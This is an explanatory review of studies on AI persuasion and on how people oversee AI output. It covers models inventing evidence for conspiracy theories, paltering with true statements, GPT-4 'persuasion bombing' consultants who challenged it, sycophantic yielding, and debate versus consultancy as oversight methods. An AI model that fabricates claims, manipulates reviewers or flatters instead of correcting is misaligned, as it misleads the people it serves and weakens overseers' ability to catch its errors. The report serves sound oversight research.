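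Most of the experiments described so far cannot show whether people move toward the truth or toward the better persuader, because the AI argued against theories that were nearly all false or about policies with no agreed right answer. To test this, researchers have to make an AI argue for falsehoods as well. When they do, people catch some bad arguments, mainly the obvious ones, but false factual claims seem to persuade them about as well as true ones.

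### The hopeful case

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that people should welcome the recent findings. In the 2025 studies of voters and of persuasion levers, AI persuaded people mostly with evidence and argument. Stafford reasons that if an AI has to persuade people the way everyone else does, the advantage should go to whoever has the facts on their side. He expects people to stop trusting models that lie, and notes that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes a later post in which he says that what people can be persuaded of will "ground out on what can reasonably be claimed about reality".

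AI loses much of its persuasive effect when researchers forbid it to use facts, which supports his case. But this shows only that people respond to what looks like evidence, and that includes invented statistics, which few people can check in the middle of a conversation. A better test is whether AI persuades people less when it argues for something false.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. In three of the four experiments, they let the AI invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an AI that argued for a theory was nearly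 always arguing for something false.

| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory, in points | Fall in belief when it argued against, in points | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
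| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

When the AI could invent evidence, truth had no consistent advantage. Nearly nine in ten of Gemini's claims for the conspiracy theories were false, but it still raised belief in them by 16 points. One person who talked with standard GPT-4o began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and was 99% sure after the AI supplied made-up evidence.

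The study had no control conversation, so some of each shift could have happened without the AI's arguments. But the researchers assigned the two sides at random, so the gap of about 26 points between the groups in the first experiment must come from what the AI argued.

Truth did have some smaller advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The AI convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, but it was better at getting people to abandon a theory than to believe one firmly.

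People were also more careful about what they would say in public. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who said they would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for a theory, that share rose by 4 to 9 points, which could be chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing something that might be false. A reviewer who has to sign her verdict might be cautious too, although nobody in these experiments was judging an AI's work.

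The false beliefs were also easy to correct. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice that the AI had probably misled them, and talked with a second AI that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The person who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%. But this correction came immediately, from an AI that had the whole earlier conversation and was told to find the false claims in it. A reviewer misled by an AI usually won't be warned that this has happened.

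### What happens when the AI has to be accurate

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two thirds, but hardly changed its ability to argue against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. This supports part of Stafford's case, since a speaker who has to be accurate finds it harder to defend a falsehood. But the improvement came from a change in the AI's behaviour, and the listeners were no better at judging what they heard.

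OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had a similar rule. When the researchers told it to promote theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theories in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points on average. The other three recent models mostly followed the instruction, so the protection depends on how a developer trains its model.

Accuracy also does not guarantee honesty. When the version of GPT-4o with the accuracy rule did argue for a theory, its effect was about 64% as large as the standard version's. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Someone who checked each sentence for errors would not catch it. For example, an AI could say that the flag moves in the film of the Moon landing and leave out that the astronauts were twisting the pole.

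### Whether listeners notice false claims

The contest between AI and expert persuaders gives more direct evidence about what listeners notice. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between the 13 groups of persuaders, but 75% when they counted only accurate claims. If false claims had done nothing to persuade people, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. With so few groups, the drop could be due to chance, but the researchers also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive effect. People who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much as people who heard fewer.

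Participants also said whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05, so inaccuracy explained about a quarter of 1% of the variation in suspicion. The correlation would have been below 1 even if people had noticed every false claim, because a persuader can be wrong without lying, and any mistakes by the automated fact-checker would have lowered it further. Still, a correlation this close to zero suggests that people did not often notice false claims.

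False claims do not seem to be especially persuasive either. Stafford notes that in the study of persuasion levers, telling a model to persuade people regardless of the truth did not make it more persuasive. The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, but their inaccuracy did not seem to be what persuaded people.

People's opinions of the AI were also a poor guide to whether it was misleading them. In the first two conspiracy experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, and considered it about equally unbiased in both cases. Across all four experiments, however, Costello and colleagues report slightly better overall ratings for the AI when it argued against a theory, so people may not generally prefer the misleading version. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users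 were harder to persuade. General scepticism about AI would protect a reviewer from bad arguments, but also make her less responsive to good ones.

### A quiz with money at stake

People might be more careful if mistakes cost them money. Liu, Salvi and colleagues tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), using a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people took it alone. Others exchanged messages with a partner, who was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

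In a follow-up experiment, the partner was DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and some of the questions were different. The last column of the table is the average of the two columns before it.

| Partner | Correct when alone | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer | Average with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
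| Another person | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

The average scores show how well people could judge arguments. When a question has two possible answers and a partner is right half the time, the partner's choice of answer gives no useful information. Only the arguments could help, so people who could tell good arguments from bad ones should have scored higher with a partner than alone. Participants scored no higher with Claude or another person than they did alone, and somewhat lower with DeepSeek.

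The arguments for right answers did have a higher success rate. People working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, and Claude's honest arguments corrected about two fifths of those mistakes. Its deceptive arguments spoiled only about a fifth of the answers that people would otherwise have got right. But many people probably just knew the answer, so the difference may not mean that they saw through the deceptive arguments.

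A reviewer's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes. In the quiz, when Claude was wrong, its arguments reduced accuracy from 70% to 55%. If reviewers responded the same way, they would catch more mistakes by deciding without hearing the AI's arguments, although they would also reject more correct work.

The quiz gives some support to Stafford's prediction that people will stop trusting a model that misleads them. As the quiz went on, people became less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their acceptance of its right answers did not clearly change. After confidently rejecting one of its wrong answers, people went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who reject a wrong answer may be more sceptical to begin with, but those with a human partner showed almost no such difference. However, people could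 probably recognise a deceptive argument only when they already knew the answer, so a model that was wrong only about things they did not know would give them little reason to suspect it.

### Explanations with faulty logic

Faulty reasoning may be easier to spot than false information, because a listener can notice it without knowing more about the subject. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,192 Americans. About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia statements, on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI then told them whether each statement was true or false, sometimes with an explanation generated by GPT-3, a much older model than today's, and they could revise their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong.

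A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.3. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This does not necessarily mean they are more convincing, because honest explanations often support what people already think, which leaves less room for their ratings to change.

Some of the deceptive explanations were also logically invalid, meaning they would not have supported the AI's verdict even if true. For example, an AI might say that a headline about a mayor's resignation is true because she won her last election by a wide margin, which has nothing to do with whether she resigned. Invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines less than valid ones did. For true headlines, which the AI wrongly called false, the difference could have been due to chance.

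People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no more resistant to the deceptive explanations than others. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the published version, reports that people who were confident in their own knowledge were sometimes more easily misled. But people rated their knowledge after judging the headline, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel more knowledgeable.

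The trivia results deserve less weight. The paper's example of a true statement is that the black box in a plane is black. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation the researchers classed as deceptive was correct.

### Advice without reasons

If people often accept poor reasons, they may also change their minds without being given any. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with small moral dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that they would get $300 for it online. These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the experiment tests whether people respond to reasons, not whether they move toward the truth.

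In the main experiment, 663 people judged a dilemma, asked an AI for advice on other problems, then judged the same dilemma again after reading the AI's recommendation to make the selfish choice. The researchers varied what came with the recommendation:

- Some people read sensible reasons, such as how useful the extra $100 would be.
- Some read no reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma of about the same length.
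- Others read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated if sold too cheaply.

The AI's recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish choice on a 100-point scale. Adding sensible reasons made no detectable difference. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI as long as its advice "seems good enough".

That conclusion may be too strong. Judging from the reported averages, advice with sensible reasons moved people about 10 points. By a rough calculation from the paper's statistics, the reasons could have added between 0 and about 7 points, so they could have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation without the experiment detecting it. People also already knew everything relevant about the laptop, and reasons may matter more when they contain new information, as they did in the conspiracy experiments.

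The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the AI's recommendation. The researchers had not predicted this, and nobody judged the dilemma twice without advice, so some of the shift could have happened anyway. But the recommendation was clearly less persuasive with absurd reasons than with no reasons.

An earlier experiment in the same paper is less encouraging. The researchers made the AI give 490 people either useful or useless advice before it commented on the dilemma. For example, it told one person who asked about lazy teammates that daily interpretive dance would help. People given useless advice trusted the AI much less, but its later advice about the dilemma, which was sensibly written, influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. In the quiz, people did become more resistant to Claude. This may be because they had seen it argue for wrong answers to the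 same sort of question, whereas bad advice about teammates may seem to have little to do with selling a laptop. Still, a reviewer who says she distrusts an AI may be following its advice.

### The errors people catch

People in these experiments seem to have compared an argument with what they already knew and checked whether its parts made sense together. That is enough to reject a wrong answer to a familiar question, an absurd reason, or an explanation unrelated to the conclusion, but not to detect an invented fact about an unfamiliar subject or a set of true facts that leaves out the important one.

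Suppose an AI tells a reviewer that its code is safe because it passed nine tests. If she knows that one of the tests has nothing to do with safety, she may object. If the AI made up a result, she will find out only by running the test herself. If all nine results are real but the code failed a tenth test that the AI did not mention, rerunning those nine will not reveal the failure. She has to ask what else the AI tested or think of the missing test herself.

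People most easily catch the mistakes that a capable AI is least likely to make. GPT-3 sometimes gave explanations that did not support its verdicts, but GPT-4o wrote about sentient laptops only because the researchers instructed it to. As models improve, their wrong answers should have fewer visible faults, so a reviewer who relies on spotting bad arguments may catch fewer errors even if she is just as careful.

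## What happens when people check an AI's work by questioning it

A reviewer who cannot tell from an explanation whether an AI's answer is right can ask it questions, point out problems or disagree. This helps less than one might hope, because some AI models defend wrong answers when challenged and others back down too easily, so neither response is strong evidence of who is right. Reviewers also leave errors in place that they could have found without asking anything.

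### Where people serve as a check

When reviewers rate answers that developers will use for training, approving one bad answer can affect many later ones. At work, people check AI output before anyone acts on it, for example by reading code before a company runs it or comparing an AI's reading of an X-ray with their own.

EU law will soon require some of these checks. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that a recent amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The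 earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as grading students, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 14 is mainly about making oversight possible. Whether overseers actually catch errors is a question for experiments.

### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists measure how far advice moves someone by asking for an answer before and after the person sees it:

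weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a surveyor thinks a repair will cost €10,000, an AI estimates €14,000, and the surveyor settles on €11,000. The surveyor has moved €1,000 of the €4,000 between the two estimates, so the weight on advice is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the surveyor ignored the advice and 1 if the surveyor adopted it completely.

The right weight for the AI's estimate depends on how accurate each side is. Suppose the surveyor's estimates typically miss by €2,000 and the AI's by €1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 0.8. If they tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, because the surveyor's estimate adds nothing useful.

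People usually give too little weight to advice from other people. They often move only about a third of the way toward another person's estimate, even when averaging the two estimates would be more accurate. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, although experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than other people did.

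Experts can also undervalue good advice from an AI. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), seeing an AI's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while seeing contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own information, although the same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both a radiologist and an AI.

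So automation bias is not universal, and telling every reviewer to be more sceptical could make some of them less accurate. The radiologists needed to trust the AI more, and to realise that its agreement with them was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

### Teachers correcting a grade

A reviewer often sees the AI's answer before forming her own, so she has no initial answer to compare with her final one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a recommended grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI.

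The recommended grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. Each teacher then gave the grade they thought was right. The table shows how far, on average, their grades were from the fair one.

| Recommended grade of 5 | Fair grade | Error left when a colleague was said to have graded | Error left when an AI was said to have graded |
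|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label made the remaining error larger. The averages differed by 0.2 points, or 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject and region, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5 points. They measured the size of the remaining error, not how many teachers corrected the grade, although Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the result as teachers being less likely to correct it.

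The label made no detectable difference when the grade was too lenient, but that estimate was imprecise, and an increase of 0.3 points is plausible. However, a test that combined both situations found that the label mattered more for harsh grades.

Teachers made errors whichever label they saw, and this may be more worrying. They could have worked out the fair grade by counting the correct answers, yet their grades were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points away from it, when the recommendation was only 3 points away. If they would otherwise have given the fair grade, they gave the harsh recommendation a weight of roughly 0.5 from either source. But nobody graded the exercise without seeing a recommendation, so the study cannot show how much of the error the recommendation caused. Some teachers may have thought that a 2 was too low for a student who had tried.

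It is also unclear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". The paper's statistical analysis supports this explanation, but teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with it. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so their grades may have influenced the ratings rather than the reverse.

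The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and little or none among the others. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the differences could be due to chance. Still, the results don't suggest that familiarity with technology makes someone a better reviewer.

Medical training may not be enough either. DHInsights reports on experiments led by psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, in which doctors were no better than lay people at spotting an AI's mistakes in classifying patients by their sensitivity to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, and the doctors did not notice. People sometimes think an ineffective treatment works even when no AI is involved, so this is weaker evidence of deference than the teacher experiment.

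### Consultants questioning GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Unlike the teachers, the consultants could ask for reasons and argue. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

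The consultants checked facts, pointed out flaws and disagreed with the model, according to Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*. Walsh reports that GPT-4's replies escalated as the challenges continued:

1. It first added statistics and other information in support of its original conclusion.
2. When the consultants pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion.
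3. If they continued, it combined more tactics, such as defending its credibility, repeating its logic and building rapport.

GPT-4 sometimes admitted an error but called it minor, or blamed the consultant for not providing the data. It also told consultants they were right but didn't change its recommendation. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm people. This is especially concerning because AI seems to persuade partly by making many claims.

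The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could respond this way, but much weaker evidence that the questions caused the escalation, because Walsh describes no comparison group. The consultants who objected most may have received the worst recommendations, or GPT-4 may have used more tactics in any long conversation. A randomised experiment could settle this by having some consultants challenge the model and others ask neutral follow-up questions.

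Another problem is that a good reply to a challenge can look like persuasion. If a consultant asks why one brand is the best investment, a helpful answer will include figures and reasoning, whether or not the recommendation is correct. Downes (2026) similarly objects that GPT-4 responded much as people do when asked to validate an answer. Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer. The website State of AI reports that the researchers deliberately set a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, which suggests that they had one in mind. But to learn whether GPT-4 defended bad recommendations as strongly as good ones, the researchers would also have needed tasks that it got right.

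The number of prompts also makes the evidence look stronger than it may be. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?*, by the training company Skills4Good AI, reports 132 attempts to check the model's work. If that is right, only about 3% of the prompts were challenges, an average of fewer than two per consultant. That article and Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) both give the number of consultants as 244, not 72. The 72 may be the members of this larger group who tried to check the answers, which would mean that most of the group never tried, but neither source explains the difference.

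The classified replies also don't show how often GPT-4 succeeded in persuading the consultants. One of the researchers, Steven Randazzo, warns that people may accept an answer because an AI has persuaded them or worn them down. To measure how often this happened, the researchers would need to compare each consultant's judgement before and after GPT-4 defended its answer.

GPT-4 was released in 2023, and developers have since released much more capable models and changed their training methods. The study therefore shows one way that review can fail, but it doesn't measure how often review fails with current models.

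### Defending right and wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes a comparison that the consultant study lacked. In it, AI models and people argued for either the true or the false answer to a question.

| Persuader | Success when arguing for the true answer | Success when arguing for the false answer | Conversations in which the persuader conceded |
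|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 81% | 71% | 12 of 677 |
| Person | 59% | 34% | 17 of 178 |

The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether they argued for the truth or against it, but its advantage was larger when it was wrong. Arguing for the truth raised the AI's success rate by 10 percentage points and the humans' by 25.

People's confidence beforehand also made a difference. In the first conversations with an AI, when their average confidence was 90%, the AI succeeded 82% of the time with true answers and 60% with false ones. In the final conversations, when their average confidence was 47%, the rates were 81% and 78%, a gap that could be due to chance. Confident people may have known more about the question, and knowledge also seemed to protect people in the earlier quiz. A reviewer is most likely to need the AI's explanation when she is unsure, but she may also be least able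 to judge it then.

The AI conceded in less than 2% of conversations, compared with almost 10% for the human persuaders. Leaving out the concessions raises the AI's success rate with false answers from 71% to 73% but does not change its rate with true ones, so most of the concessions probably came when it was arguing for a false answer. But even if all 12 did, and half the conversations were about false answers, the AI conceded in only about one in 28 of the conversations where it should have. Its task was to win the argument, so an ordinary assistant might concede more readily.

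### When the AI gives way

An AI that concedes more often is not necessarily easier to check. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 American adults to each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. Others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side. In some of these debates, the researchers also gave the model the person's personal details and earlier opinions.

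After each debate, the researchers gave the model the conversation and asked it to rate its own position. The table shows the average change, in either direction, on a five-point scale.

| What people did | Change in the person's position | Change in the AI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read an opposing statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated the standard AI | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the AI with personal details | 0.93 | 1.48 |

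Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely moved while the AI's changed substantially. Their conclusion about the AI is well supported. In the standard debates, the average gap between the two sides fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7. The AI usually became more neutral rather than switching sides. Personal details seemed to make it give way more, but by a rough calculation from the reported figures, that difference could be due to chance.

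The comparison group in the experiment also read an opposing argument. The result therefore shows that debating the AI changed people's positions little more than reading did, not that their positions couldn't be changed. The experiment also counted a shift away from the AI's view the same as a shift toward it.

Objections could move the AI without containing much evidence. It moved toward people's side 41% of the time when they used a logical argument and 40% of the time when they appealed to emotion. When one person said that selling location data "feels dystopian", the AI agreed that it could feel intrusive and moved toward their position. The researchers did not randomly assign these tactics, so the figures do not prove that the tactics were equally effective. But they suggest that an AI's agreement is a poor sign that an objection was sound.

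People also underestimated how far the AI had moved. When asked how similar its position was to their own at the start and the end, they reported about two thirds to three quarters of the measured change, after adjusting for the different scales. In the consultant study, GPT-4 told people they were right but kept its recommendation. Reviewers should therefore compare an AI's conclusions before and after a challenge, and ignore how agreeable it sounds.

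GPT-4o may have given way easily because the researchers had assigned its position and the topics had no correct answers. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models changed their answers to knowledge questions, which do have correct answers, when someone pushed them toward a right or wrong answer over several turns. It reports a "concerning trend" toward sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in the newer models of the time.

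Training on people's ratings is one likely reason that AI models abandon correct answers when questioned. Jiang and colleagues point out that such training encourages a model to accommodate its users. Suppose a reviewer tells an AI that its correct calculation is wrong. If the AI apologises and changes the answer, the reviewer may rate the reply highly because it seems responsive. A model trained on many such ratings could learn to accept corrections whether or not they are right.

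### What a reviewer can learn from pushing back

How much a reviewer learns from an AI's response depends on how differently the AI behaves when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose she is 70% sure its answer is correct but tells it she thinks the answer is wrong. The table applies Bayes' rule to this case for three invented models.

| Model | Gives way when wrong | Gives way when right | Her confidence if it stands firm | Her confidence if it gives way |
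|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 4% | 1% | 71% | 37% |
| Agreeable | 60% | 50% | 74% | 66% |
| Discerning | 80% | 10% | 91% | 23% |

If a reviewer challenges a stubborn model, a concession is a serious warning that its answer is wrong, but she will rarely get one, and she learns almost nothing when it stands firm. If the model is agreeable, she learns little whether it concedes or not. Disagreement is a useful test only if the model is discerning, and a reviewer usually doesn't know which kind she has. She could find out by challenging the model on questions whose answers she already knows, including some it got right, though it might behave differently on harder questions.

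Her challenge can also bias the answer. If she says that she suspects a security flaw, an agreeable model may report one just to agree with her. She could instead start two separate conversations, saying in one that she thinks the code is safe and in the other that she thinks it is flawed. If the AI agrees with her both times, its agreement gives her no evidence about the code.

Questions are more useful when they produce something a reviewer can check without relying on the AI. Asking whether it is sure that the code rejects forged passwords will get her another argument, but if she asks for an input that would expose a failure, she can run it herself. If the code fails, she will know it is faulty even if the AI still defends it. If it passes, she will know only that it handles that input safely. The researchers who studied the consultants likewise advise people to check facts outside the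 chat. Tomaino found that people tend to argue back less with an AI, so a reviewer may also do better to list her checks before the conversation starts.

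## Which arrangements keep a human judge's verdict accurate

Sometimes a reviewer has no code to run or source to look up, and must decide from arguments alone. Of the methods researchers have tested to make such decisions more reliable, the best supported are having a second AI argue the other side and having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Both seem to work mainly by stopping a misleading AI from talking people out of right answers, and do less to correct people who start out wrong.

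### Hearing both sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. The method, called debate, depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer that is right half the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, first used people as debaters to stand in for more capable future AI. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read, though they could quote short passages to the judge. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the two methods worked equally well.

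The judges' mistakes suggest that better arguers should make debate more reliable and consultancy less so. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The prediction is plausible, but it comes from only 19 participants, six of whom belonged to the research team.

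The judges in that experiment had no earlier opinion about the stories. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and chose 68 judges who already had views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. They said whether a claim was true and how sure they were, went through three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

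| Session | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultancy, consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows combine the paper's more detailed figures and show that consultancy had a large effect in both directions. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer. Only 49.3% of these judges kept that answer (39.5% of those with mainstream views and 60.9% of sceptics).

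Rahman and colleagues also grouped the sessions by how sure judges were of their first answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Initial confidence | Right answers lost after debate | Right answers lost after consultancy | Wrong answers corrected after debate | Wrong answers corrected after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| 40 to 70 | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
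| 70 to 100 | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

Judges abandoned far fewer right answers after a debate than after a consultancy, whatever their initial confidence. The differences in how many wrong answers they corrected could all be due to chance. In a consultancy, confident judges were less likely than less confident ones to change their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

Judges with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics gained less than 5 points, which could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two groups. Each judge also took part in many sessions, so the evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests.

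### A second test of debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so earlier sessions could not influence them. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. About half the participants held a mistaken general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, such as that American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing supersonic market or that it had only funded early research.

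Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 in the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The number of people who changed their answers reveals the same pattern as in the COVID-19 experiment:

| | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 19 | 4 |
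| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 | 18 |

Debate and consultancy each corrected about a fifth of the participants, but consultancy misled more than a fifth, compared with about one in 23 for debate. Consultancy also raised participants' average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate.

The 16-point gain from debate is probably too high an estimate. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so it had more room to improve. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered on their own before joining a group discussion. Across everyone who read a debate and answered alone, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 points. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

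### Several judges instead of one

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them are right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have, so it can't correct their errors when an AI has misled them.

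Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their answers. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident answers, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result for any method they tried with people. But after the debate, weighted voting beat simple voting by only two groups out of 72, which is poor evidence that weighting helps.

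There is better evidence that confidence carries some information after a debate. In a larger pool of answers, about 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of the answers that people gave with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of answers were that confident. An organisation could accept these high-confidence answers and send the rest for further review. Doing the same after a consultancy would be risky, because consultancy raised confidence but not accuracy.

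Another group discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, but this did not make them more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the question with two AI models improved, but too little to rule out chance.

Discussion could even make verdicts less accurate if a correct minority gives way to a mistaken majority. The evidence on this comes from panels of AI judges, not people. Carro and colleagues instructed each AI judge to hold either a true or a false general belief, then let three or seven of them discuss a debate. When every judge on a three-member panel was the same model, judges in a correct minority abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy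 from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, correct minorities switched to the majority view 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8%. However, these judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the backgrounds made the difference.

People also conform to a majority, as the students did when they judged the lengths of lines. It therefore seems sensible to collect reviewers' verdicts separately and to choose reviewers who are unlikely to share a mistaken belief.

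### Why debate may help less in practice

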